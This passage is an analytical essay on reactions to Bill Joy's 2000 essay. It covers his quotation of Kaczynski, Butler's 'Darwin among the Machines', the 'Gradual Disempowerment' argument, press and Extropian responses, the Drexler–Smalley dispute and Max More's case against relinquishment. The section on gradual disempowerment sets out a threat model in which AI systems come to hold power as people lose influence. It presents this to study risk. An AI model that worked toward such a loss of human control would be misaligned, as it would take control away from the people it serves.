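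UnHerd quotes Fleming's finding that Kaczynski took his ideas from three well-known academics: the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. According to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), Ellul helped to save French Jews during the Holocaust and never became an anti-technology radical. Neither Kaczynski's bombings nor Ellul's conduct determines whether the ideas are true.

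A better reason for letting the crimes count is that Kaczynski acted on his theory, and a theory that recommends murder probably contains a mistake. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) finds the mistake in moral assumptions that Kaczynski never defends. Kaczynski counts the harm that technology does but gives almost no weight to the harm it prevents. He admits, for example, that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but says that he could accept the risk "stoically". Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not be equally stoical about their own troubles. If the benefits of industry count for nothing, people lose nothing of value when it collapses, and almost any violence that hastens the collapse will seem worthwhile.

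The forecast that Joy quoted does not depend on this way of counting. Someone can accept the forecast, value vaccines and electricity, and look for a peaceful way to keep people in charge. Moen notes that Joy, Nick Bostrom and the ethicist Julian Savulescu share some of Kaczynski's worries but reject his remedy. Bostrom and Savulescu, who both defend human enhancement, want more research on existential risk and stronger international institutions. Moen also finds a second unsupported assumption, that the only alternatives to pre-industrial life are extinction and something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. This assumption does affect the passage Joy quoted, because Kaczynski describes no future in which people control intelligent machines and live well.

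An author's credibility matters when readers have to take the author's word. Readers can test Kaczynski's reasoning about dependence for themselves, but they can't check his statement, a few paragraphs later, that he could envision no plausible scenarios "any more palatable" than the ones he had described. He was a poor judge of such scenarios because he ignored what technology had done for people.

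Kaczynski had also thought about how to win over readers like Joy. In paragraph 187 of the manifesto, he advises revolutionaries to attract people who are "intelligent, thoughtful and rational", since such people influence others, and to address them as rationally as possible. He intended parts of the manifesto to sound sensible to such readers, which is a reason to check the passage Joy quoted with extra care. This is not evidence of deceit, and in the same paragraph he tells revolutionaries never to intentionally distort facts.

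Fleming's research weakens two quick ways of dismissing Kaczynski. Fleming read the journals, drafts and letters in Kaczynski's archives, including copies of much of what the FBI took from his cabin. Kaczynski sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia, but Fleming finds little evidence of psychosis or delusions, so Joy's phrase "criminally insane" was probably wrong as a diagnosis. Prosecutors argued that the ideology was a cover for hatred, but Fleming concludes that Kaczynski meant what he wrote. In 1971 Kaczynski did write in his journal that his motive was "simply personal revenge", but in the same entry he said he wanted revenge on the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for what was happening to freedom.

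Joy paired the Kaczynski passage with the extract from Moravec's *Robot* about robots squeezing humans out of existence, which he called "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Moravec welcomed that future while Kaczynski wanted to prevent it, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for their similar forecasts. But both men assumed that machines would surpass people at everything, which nobody could show in 2000.

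### Samuel Butler and "Gradual Disempowerment"

The argument is much older than the manifesto. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler suggested that machines were evolving far faster than animals and that people were becoming more subservient to them every day, as more people spent their lives tending them. He expected humans to end up like horses and dogs, well looked after by their superiors. He proposed destroying every machine, and added that if people could not do this, it would prove that their servitude had already begun.

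Butler's letter was at least partly satirical, but it describes people slowly becoming dependent on machines and unable to turn back, and it compares them to domestic animals. In *Forward to Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski acknowledged that Butler had foreshadowed the idea that technology escapes human control. Joy could also have found Butler through George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he quoted and which takes its title from the letter. Butler's remedy was as drastic as Kaczynski's, but a writer can quote Butler without a disclaimer because he never hurt anyone.

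Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a much fuller modern version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

| | Kaczynski's passage | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the change | Machines can do everything better than people | Machines become more competitive than people in almost every role, step by step |
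| Why people give up control | The machines' decisions bring better results | The same, and competitors displace those who refuse |
| Whether machines must seek power | No | No |
| Why people cannot go back | They cannot run society without the machines | They have lost the economic and political power they would need |
| What happens to people | Unknown if machines decide; extinction or a tame existence if an elite does | Loss of influence, perhaps of basic necessities, possibly extinction |
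| What to do | Overthrow industrial society | Research and governance to protect human influence |

Kulveit and colleagues' main addition is an explanation of why society would stop serving people, which Kaczynski left out. They say that economies and governments currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because they need people. Around 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work, and that link weakens if AI does the work instead. Likewise, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to make sure that its citizens are represented.

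This also helps fill the gap in Kaczynski's account of the elite. Voters could in principle use the state to protect themselves, but companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass to AI systems as well as to a few rich people. They also describe a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but no longer decide what the economy is for. This resembles the life of Kaczynski's well-kept domestic animals, though Kulveit and colleagues object to the loss of human potential and do not mention a need for struggle.

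Kaczynski later gave a similar explanation. In *The techies' wet-dreams* (2016), an attack on Kurzweil and other believers in technological immortality, he wrote that governments and corporations look after the old and the disabled because they still need the services of most people, who would resent harsh treatment of those groups. Once machines surpass everybody, such organisations "will find no advantage in taking care of anyone". In his 1995 account the elite kept control of the world, but he now expected them to disappear too, since humans cost more to maintain than machines. The later version is more consistent, but he presents it as the certain result of natural selection among organisations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a risk that people might still reduce, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

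Both accounts share a weakness, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies as the assumption that AI will progress without interruption while human power declines. Kaczynski at least made the assumption openly, when he supposed that industrial society would survive and work smoothly. If displacing workers and customers damaged the economy enough to halt AI development, that decline might stop before it became irreversible. This objection applies to the argument whether Kaczynski or the academics make it.

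### Rewarding violence with attention

Quoting a terrorist who killed partly to find readers may be a mistake even if his argument is sound. In *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, one of Kaczynski's long-standing correspondents calls the killings deplorable but says they forced the problem of technology into public view, and that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won". That claim could encourage anyone tempted to copy him.

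Some people have copied Kaczynski. Fleming reports that the manifesto exists in more than a dozen languages and has readers from anarchists to neo-fascists. UnHerd quotes Fleming as saying that Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje, the Mexican group behind the 2011 campus bombing, "picked up where Kaczynski left off". Because of such imitators, terrorism researchers sometimes take precautions. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), from a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, has no links to primary sources, "for ethical reasons".

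Moen argues for discussing the manifesto anyway. It is already famous, and he thinks the worst situation is one in which many people know Kaczynski's ideas and nobody criticises them carefully. Showing where the reasoning fails might dissuade a reader whom condemnation would not. This is a good defence of Moen's own article but a weaker one of Joy's, because Joy reprinted three paragraphs and said little about what was wrong with them. Joy could reply that he was not giving in to a threat, since the bombings had stopped, and that he added very little publicity to a text that two national newspapers had already published.

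Joy did, however, give Kaczynski something new, a respectable supporter. In the foreword to *Technological Slavery*, a collection of his writings, Kaczynski defends his prediction of disaster as "not an eccentric opinion" by citing Joy, the British Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the American judge Richard Posner. He says Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and would hardly fear it without good reason. The publisher went further and used an extract from Joy's essay as an endorsement in the book's front matter. The extract omits the word "murderous" and replaces "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]", which removes two of Joy's most important precautions. Kaczynski had written in 2009 that he had no control over how the book was promoted.

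In the same foreword, Kaczynski complains that no conventionally published writer he knows of has said openly that only the collapse of technological society can prevent a greater disaster. He attributes this to "timidity". A simpler explanation is that most of them disagreed. Joy, for example, thought people could limit particular technologies and keep the rest.

Still, a person who feared the association in 2000 had reason to. Fleming describes how conservative commentators used the manifesto in the mid-1990s to discredit environmentalists, after the left had blamed Republicans and the National Rifle Association for the Oklahoma City bombing. Tony Snow, a television host and former presidential speechwriter, wrote that he was struck most by the manifesto's resemblance to Vice President Al Gore's book *Earth in the Balance*. The comparison was unfair, since Fleming's archival work shows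 that Kaczynski took almost none of his ideas from environmentalists and opposed technology mainly for what it did to human nature. Joy was more open to such a comparison because, unlike Gore, he had quoted Kaczynski.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, more boldly risked being associated with Kaczynski in February 2009 by publishing an essay called *The Unabomber Was Right* on his blog, The Technium. Kelly agreed with Kaczynski that technology forms a single self-perpetuating system with tendencies of its own. He quoted the passage about drifting into dependence and found it hard to argue against, since autopilots already flew aircraft and algorithms ran electrical grids. He added that turning off the internet would be difficult if other people wanted to keep it on.

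But Kelly rejected the premise that technology reduces freedom. He argued that people all over the world leave villages for cities because they find more choices there, and that Kaczynski had stocked his own cabin from shops. Destroying civilisation would also kill billions of people, as Kaczynski had more or less conceded in an interview. Kelly's argument is strong evidence against Kaczynski's view of the past two centuries, but it does not refute the forecast about machines, because people in that forecast also choose every step for its benefits.

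Boing Boing (2009) recommended Kelly's essay and immediately explained that Kelly did not mean Kaczynski was right to murder people. It then added another quotation because many commenters had not read the essay. When Kelly quoted the manifesto at length in a later book, he acknowledged that some people were deeply upset. He explained, in a passage reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants*, that Kaczynski often stated the case for technology's autonomy better than Kelly could. Like Kurzweil, Kelly wanted technology to continue, so readers who got past the title could see that he did not share Kaczynski's aim. Joy lacked this protection because he was asking people to stop some technology, and he had to persuade them that he meant something entirely different from the man he was quoting.

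## Reception in the press and industry, and the charge of Luddism

Most people who answered Joy in print accepted that he did not side with Kaczynski. Newspapers and television presented the essay as a serious warning, the letters Wired printed were mostly favourable, and the best-known hostile replies focused on whether relinquishment could work. But some readers called his argument Luddite, beginning the day after the magazine went on sale. The bluntest wrote on the Extropians' mailing list, where opponents of technology already had little support.

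### News coverage

Markoff's story in the New York Times of 13 March 2000 was mostly about Joy's fears and achievements. It mentioned Kaczynski late, in two short paragraphs, and its quotation from Joy left out his remark that Kaczynski was "clearly a Luddite" and the words "in this single passage". Readers learned that Joy saw merit in Kaczynski's reasoning, but not that he meant only three paragraphs of it.

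The charge of Luddism did Joy little visible harm. The Globe and Mail called him respected in the headline of *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000). On Good Morning America, Charles Gibson told viewers that people were comparing the article to the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Postrel, who quoted the broadcast, pointed out that Joy himself had made the comparison in his interview with the Washington Post. By July, according to Karin, Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN and in several forums of the Aspen Institute. In November, Brill's Content, a magazine about the media, put him on its list of influential people.

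The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay a landmark. The British technology site thought Joy's inspection plan impractical and doubted that a robotic world was possible within its readers' lifetimes. It also suggested that the relative failure of artificial intelligence might point to a provable law that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor. Chess programs could already beat the people who wrote them, so such a law would have had to allow for machines that outperform their inventors at particular tasks.

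Journalists were at least as interested in Joy himself as in his argument. On nettime, a mailing list about internet culture, cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, recommended the essay because of Joy's credentials, not the novelty of its ideas. Joy's good press is therefore weak evidence of how the same newspapers would have treated an unknown author, who would probably have got no coverage.

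Wired News, which by then had a different owner from the magazine, reported that Silicon Valley was largely indifferent. Nathan Myhrvold, who was on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, had told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, and that he thought it was "because change frightens them". The insult "Luddite" is based on the same idea, though Myhrvold did not use the word. This idea explains a warning by the state of mind of the person who gives it, so it would apply equally well to a warning that turned out to be true.

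Colleagues had dismissed Joy's concerns before he published. *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, Piller's sympathetic column for the Los Angeles Times, quoted him on their reaction: "I don't know where these people hide their fear." Their indifference may have had nothing to do with Kaczynski. In March 2000 most people in Silicon Valley were busy, many were newly rich, and the dangers Joy described were decades away.

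### Readers who did call it Luddite

In a 14 March thread on the Extropians' list titled *Luddites are everywhere!*, John Clark wrote that Joy, who wrote Wired's cover story, had expressed sympathy for Kaczynski's ideas, if not his methods, and wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge. Clark called this "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it bizarre, and a little sad, coming from the chief scientist of Sun. Lorrey (2000), whose reply preserves Clark's message, suggested that Joy must be in his dotage.

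Neither man offered an argument in this exchange, perhaps because neither thought he needed one among friends. Clark reported Joy's position fairly accurately, including the distinction Joy had carefully drawn between ideas and methods. But the distinction did not help Joy, because Clark objected to the ideas themselves.

Kilty argued with the essay point by point, and began by saying that Joy called his own concerns "New Luddite" thinking and believed that Kaczynski's manifesto expressed them well. Joy did neither, and the phrase came from Kurzweil's heading for the passage. The mistake shows how the way Joy presented the quotation could mislead even an attentive reader, because the heading, the quotation and his partial agreement with it appear close together near the start, while his denial that he was a Luddite comes much later.

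According to The Register, which named no one, "sensationalists", or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had "pounced" on the Kaczynski extract within days. Some such remarks did circulate, including in the Extropians' thread, but the critics who wrote at length seldom emphasized the extract.

Wired's July issue offers a better sample of opinion, because it gave about ten pages to responses from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired*, by an extropian who had expected readers to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here", expresses disappointment that most of the responses were generally favourable. At the least, readers praised Joy and the magazine for raising the subject. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of seeing a technologist step up to the podium "like a responsible adult", and joked that one should always have the moral crisis first. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books,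 recalled that Edmund Burke, after a lecture by the painter Joshua Reynolds, said he had heard an angel speak. O'Reilly wished that political leaders would be as moved by Joy.

The post reproduces four of the 85 letters, from Sterling, O'Reilly, Kurzweil and Vinge. None mentions Kaczynski or Luddites, or attacks Joy for the quotation. The extropian who wrote the post brought up Kaczynski, complaining that many readers agreed with Joy's "(and the Unabomber's) forebodings". The four letters are a small sample, and the writer chose them because they came from advocates of technology who had been surprisingly kind. Wired's editors also decided which letters to print, and they had no reason to hide praise for their own cover story. Still, the overall tally is fairly believable because it comes from someone who wanted the opposite result.

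The same writer predicted that "relinquishment" would become a buzzword, used by every group that hoped to coerce others, from Greenpeace to the Moral Majority, the conservative Christian organisation. Joy had risked his reputation by quoting Kaczynski, but the extropian feared a different kind of association, in which people who wanted to forbid other things would borrow Joy's reputation.

Some of Joy's admirers had wider aims. When he spoke at Harvard in May 2000, The Harvard Crimson quoted Zack Exley, who ran a political satire website, as saying that unplanned growth was "the core religious belief of capitalism" and that Joy was a courageous heretic for opposing it. Piller reported that the historian Theodore Roszak, a long-standing critic of computers, thought corporations were much more likely to lose control of new technologies than terrorists were to abuse them on a large scale. To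 libertarians, this kind of support probably discredited Joy more than his quotation from Kaczynski did.

### Objections to the remedy

In her reply for Reason, a libertarian magazine, Postrel mentioned the Unabomber twice, both times in passing, and never called Joy a Luddite. Her accusation was political: she described Joy's essay as a call for "a static world", an assault on commerce and "the same old attack on the open society". Most of her reply, however, is about whether Joy's plan could work.

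She began from Joy's premise that anyone with the knowledge could use these technologies. If so, inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and bathroom on a planet with six billion potential developers, whereas only a few dozen leading physicists could have built, or declined to build, the atomic bomb. American authorities could not even find a suspected abortion-clinic bomber hiding in the hills of North Carolina. The motives for evading a ban would also be strong. Governments would want weapons, China and India would want prosperity, and some rich people would always want to live forever or cure someone they loved.

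This is a real difficulty for Joy, because the more accurate his forecast is, the less a ban would prevent. His best answer is that the dangerous work still needed laboratories and rare skills in 2000, and he wanted to stop it before it became easy. Postrel anticipated this answer and argued that even current research would not be hard to conduct in secret, but she gave no evidence, and the claim is much less obvious than her point about garages.

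Another of Postrel's arguments fails because it mistakes a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Joy had written that if humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was headed, "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish". Postrel answered that six billion people will never agree on such things, and concluded that we cannot understand what to relinquish. But Joy had not said that agreement was necessary, and governments banned chemical weapons without such agreement.

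She favored resilience over relinquishment. To her, resilience meant having as much knowledge as possible and many different ways to recover from a disaster. She noted that when the United States gave up biological weapons, it kept its Centers for Disease Control and continued to inoculate its troops. It is a good example, and Joy was investing in biodefence six years later. But resilience helps only if some people survive, and Joy was writing about extinction.

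In March 2001 George Gilder and Richard Vigilante replied to Joy with "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!" in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine that Gilder then owned. They doubted that the dangers were technically feasible. Kurzweil criticised them for this, though he had his own objections to Joy's remedy.

*Not By Reason Alone*, Michael Dertouzos's September 2000 column in MIT Technology Review, mentioned neither Kaczynski nor Luddites. Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, was also sceptical of the dangers, but his main objection was that people hardly ever know what an invention will lead to. He and his colleagues built time-shared computers in 1963 to divide the cost of a $2 million processor among many users, and the American defence department financed the Arpanet, an ancestor of the internet, so that its contractors would share machines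 instead of buying more. Both projects became important because they let people share information, which nobody had planned. Dertouzos added that people still could not agree whether cars had been good for society. He thought Joy was asking them to make much harder judgements before the inventions existed.

If that is right, though, nobody can foresee that a technology will be harmless either. Dertouzos also made a forecast when he said he saw nothing on the research horizon that would lead to intelligent machines. He proposed waiting to find out whether the dangers were more than imaginary, but waiting is sensible only if the evidence arrives before the damage. Kurzweil agreed with him on the policy but not the reasoning, and the magazine printed Kurzweil's letter with Dertouzos's rejoinder as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.

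### Brown and Duguid on what Joy left out

John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and ran its Palo Alto Research Center, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) defended Joy from the charge of Luddism before disagreeing with him, writing, "No luddite, Joy is an awe-inspiring technologist". In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) called him "clearly no Luddite". They wrote that people who doubt a new technology are usually cast as Luddites, yet Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer had been among those who warned of the dangers of nuclear weapons.

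Brown and Duguid objected that Joy had "tunnel vision" because he projected each technology forward as if nothing else would affect it. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Protesters, regulators, anxious neighbours, competing fuel producers and engineering problems had all held nuclear power back. Brown and Duguid thought that optimists and pessimists about nuclear power had both wrongly assumed that the technology would determine the outcome.

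Brown and Duguid used the arithmetic of Thomas Malthus to make a similar point about replication. In 1798 Malthus supposed that population would double every twenty-five years while food production grew by the same fixed amount each time. Two centuries contain eight such periods, so by about 2000 there would be 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, times as many people and only nine times as much food. In fact the population grew about sixfold and food production kept up, because farming improved and families became smaller. Malthus's mistaken figures helped to justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating new dangers might similarly make civil liberties look expendable.

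Genetically modified food was their most recent example of society's ability to slow a technology. Around 1999 it had seemed unstoppable. Then Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, Cargill faced boycotts in Asia, and traces of StarLink, an engineered maize, turned up where they should not have been. Licensing StarLink had earned its maker less than $1 million, and dealing with the contamination was costing it hundreds of millions.

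But many of the people who pressed on those brakes were protesters and boycotters, whom technologists liked to call Luddites. Brown and Duguid said only that Luddites "may have gleefully jumped on the Joy bandwagon". In their argument, such people matter more than the joke implies. Their argument also supports, unintentionally, the view that a public campaign against a technology can succeed. The campaign against engineered crops succeeded only partly, since research went on and American farmers continued to plant them. Joy would have needed a more complete success.

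He would also have said that society usually reacts after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first accident is fatal. Brown and Duguid answered that nothing replicates entirely by itself. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly destroys its own means of spreading, and Merkle thought that artificial replicators would work only in carefully controlled surroundings. They would therefore start out weak, and people could contain them by controlling what they depend on. This argument is quite persuasive for nanotechnology, where an engineer has to invent everything, but less so for germs, because someone who modifies a virus starts with one that already thrives in the wild.

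The physicist Freeman Dyson similarly complained in the New York Review of Books in 2003 that Joy had ignored biologists' long record of regulating and forbidding dangerous work. Dyson was right that Joy said little about this record, though it is one of scientists agreeing to stop some work for a while, as the recombinant DNA moratorium shows.

Brown and Duguid's argument was weakest on robots. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language or common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a conference on humanoid robots had rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Machines now converse fluently and learn from examples, so this reassurance is much less convincing. Their point about institutions does not depend on machines lacking intelligence and remains persuasive.

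They ended the first version by thanking Joy. Malthus and H. G. Wells, they argued, had also issued warnings that did not come true, partly because society heard them and acted. Their argument that an alarm can be useful even if it is mistaken about the future was the best case any critic made for what Joy had done.

### What Joy did next

Joy did not turn the attention into a movement. In 2000 Walker asked him whether he saw a political movement capable of constraining technological development. Joy answered that this "would be very rational", but that society lacked the institutions and would have to develop some. He continued to give talks, including one at Stanford in 2001, but founded no organisation and led no campaign. He was not satisfied with the prescriptions in his planned book, and it never appeared.

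In 2003 Joy told Wired that he wanted to give "the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute posted the remark with the comment "sounds right to me", signed CP, presumably its co-founder Christine Peterson. Joy now held a position that people who had always opposed relinquishment could support.

Joy left Sun in September 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Sun Microsystems Loses Another Key Executive* described him as "a lightning rod of opposition" to the idea that all scientific progress is good, and reported that he might work on making computer networks more secure. When an interviewer asked him that year whether he had left to become more involved in public issues, Joy talked instead about engineering projects, saying that a big one took five years and that he did not want to push another rock up a hill. According to Grimes's *Silicon Valley Saga*, he became a partner in January 2005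 at Kleiner Perkins, the venture-capital firm that had been one of Sun's original backers. That November, Termite's *The disbelievers* (2005), a question on the forum Ask MetaFilter, asked what had become of him. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *William Nelson Joy*, his latest plan is a memoir that will update the essay's ideas.

Joy's conduct shows little sign that he feared being called a Luddite. He had already taken that risk by publishing the essay, and he went on making narrower proposals in national newspapers for years. The essay did not end his career, since a leading investment firm welcomed him, though few other people had his reputation to protect them. He seems to have stopped short of a campaign because he had no remedy he believed in, and perhaps because he preferred building things.

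### Grey goo and the nanotechnologists

Eric Drexler suffered more than Joy did from the alarm the essay caused. In January 2000, two months before the essay, President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative and asked Congress for nearly half a billion dollars to fund it. Most of the scientists who hoped for this money worked on new materials, coatings and electronic components, and had no plans to build self-replicating machines. But Joy had taken his account of nanotechnology from Drexler and told a very large audience that the technology might end in grey goo.

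Researchers who wanted to calm the public could say that they would never build such machines, or that nobody could. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, took the second position. In Scientific American in September 2001, he gave two reasons why nobody could build a working "assembler", Drexler's name for a device that would build things by placing molecules exactly where they were wanted. Several neighbouring atoms move at once in a chemical reaction, so the assembler would need a finger to control each of them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

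Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. He cited the ribosome, a molecular machine in every cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that something similar was possible. Chemical & Engineering News published letters between the two in December 2003. Smalley now allowed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes need water, and that a device working in water could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his designs did not use enzymes or need water. He could fairly complain that Smalley was refuting a machine he had never proposed, but he could not point to a working assembler, and the existence of cells did not prove that one could be built.

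Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had read essays by schoolchildren near Houston, nearly half of whom took self-replicating nanobots for granted, and most of those he read were deeply worried. Children's fears have no bearing on whether an assembler would work. Smalley plainly cared about both questions, and outsiders cannot tell how much one influenced his answer to the other.

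President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that same week, authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier House version of the bill had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject, was feasible. The final act called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a well-understood process in which molecules arrange themselves, as they do in a soap film. But it still required the National Research Council to examine the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence.

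In 2004, Drexler wrote that the leaders of the field had tried to define his version of nanotechnology out of it because they feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with their funding. He had a stake in the dispute, and many chemists sincerely thought he was wrong. Joy was also not the only source of the alarm. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a murderous swarm of nanomachines, came out in 2002, and in 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. But the motive Drexler described is plausible. Scientists with grants to protect had reason enough to avoid a colleague whom the public associated with the end of the world, even if nobody mentioned Kaczynski.

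In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need machines that could replicate on their own, and Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He had long tried to discuss the dangers of a technology while also promoting it, as Yudkowsky's institute had begun to do with AI. The institute's founders moved in the same circle as Drexler and were well placed to see how that had turned out for him.

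## The transhumanist case against relinquishment

The Extropy Institute, whose members had followed Drexler's work for years, gave the transhumanist movement's fullest answer to Joy. Max More, its president, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (7 May 2000) that relinquishment could not work and would be unethical. He saved a third objection, that it would bring authoritarian control and still fail, for a separate reply. He named neither Kaczynski nor the Luddites.

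### More's essay

More began by complaining that Joy, who had attended a Foresight conference in 1989, showed no sign of having studied the work others had since done on these dangers and had never contacted the Extropy Institute. More thought someone so influential should have done both before "scaring a public already unreasonably afraid" of technologies such as genetic engineering. He also said he appreciated Joy's courage.

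Joy hoped that humanity could agree "as a species" to hold back. More's practical objection, which Postrel shared, was that six billion people would not agree, since many of them needed the benefits and the same technologies had military uses. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only some developers stopped, they would be the responsible ones, and power would pass to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they would have the best defences. He welcomed the narrower precautions that Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment but expected careless developers to ignore those too.

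In his ethical argument, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which belief in God requires little and may bring an infinite reward. Joy had similarly made relinquishment look like a small sacrifice that would prevent an enormous loss. More thought the sacrifice was large and would prevent almost nothing. Billions of people suffered from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and he called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He also suspected that he and Joy had different values, with Joy putting safety and stability first and More caring more about relieving suffering and overcoming human limits. Drawing on Nietzsche, he called mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate".

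More took the danger of AI seriously. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he granted that transhumanists had to keep addressing the danger of "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". His main remedy was for people to absorb computing into their bodies and organisations, so that there would be no separate machines to fear. He borrowed the slogan "embrace and extend" from Microsoft's business strategy. It was an unfortunate choice, because an Intel executive had testified at Microsoft's antitrust trial that the full version ended in "extinguish". The slogan also leaves open whether people would absorb the machines or be absorbed by them. If the machines improved much faster than the brains attached to them, the human part of the combination would soon contribute very little.

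On 18 May, in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) sent the Extropians' list a press release that was also going to the media. It began, "Bill Joy would have us give up our future", and included the charge that holding back would mean complicity "in the face of entropy and death". The release listed Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies. It contained neither More's praise of Joy's courage nor his concession about AI, and it did not mention Kaczynski or the Luddites.

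### Whether a partial ban is worse than none

The nuclear example supports More's argument less than he thought. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only eight had them when More wrote. *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (Rubin, 2008) pointed out that the failures of non-proliferation have not persuaded many people to put bomb designs on the Web or sell the materials freely. Rubin, a critic of transhumanism, accepted that what he called "arms race logic" is powerful, but he thought it showed only that restraint is difficult, not that it is impossible or undesirable.

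More shared Kurzweil's worry that a partial ban would leave the wrong people in charge. This worry is harder to answer, but a partial ban could still reduce the risk. Suppose ten careful laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and two careless ones each have a 10 per cent chance. The combined risk is about 27 per cent. If the careful laboratories obey a ban and the careless ones ignore it, the risk falls to 19 per cent. The remaining developers are worse on average, as More said, but fewer laboratories could cause a catastrophe.

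More could reply that careful laboratories also build defences. But in this example, they would have to cut the risk from each careless laboratory nearly in half, to about 5.4 per cent, to offset the risk they add. Their discoveries would also have to help defenders more than they helped the careless laboratories, which could copy them. Discoveries about germs may well meet this condition, since a vaccine works no matter who made the disease. More's argument is weakest for AI, which he considered one of the two most dangerous technologies, because he called for "preventative measures against rogue AIs" without saying what they would be.

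His argument is stronger if the danger is conquest. A country that gave up a decisive weapon while a hostile neighbour built it would be worse off, even if the total number of developers fell. But a government can avoid this by giving up the weapon only if its rivals submit to inspection, as Joy proposed.

### What delay costs

About 150,000 people died every day in 2000, or roughly 55 million a year, 0.9 per cent of the world's population. If the technologies Joy feared would have prevented all of those deaths, an assumption very generous to More, a year's delay would kill as many people on average as a 0.9 per cent chance of extinction. Delay would therefore save more of the people then alive than it killed if each year lowered the chance of extinction by about one percentage point or more. Joy had cited estimates of 30 per cent and higher for that risk, so on his figures even a modest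 improvement in safety would justify waiting several years.

Permanent relinquishment differs from a pause because everyone now alive would eventually die of something the abandoned technology might have cured. More's moral argument is therefore strong against permanent relinquishment but much weaker against a pause. Joy never said how long relinquishment should last.

Counting future people changes the calculation again. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that the nearby stars could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a minute fraction of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the resources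 last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

This would justify a very long pause, but not giving up the technology for good. Bostrom counted anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction, and a ban that kept people on Earth forever might qualify. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his argument as the first step in one common line of reasoning among people there who want AI to slow down.

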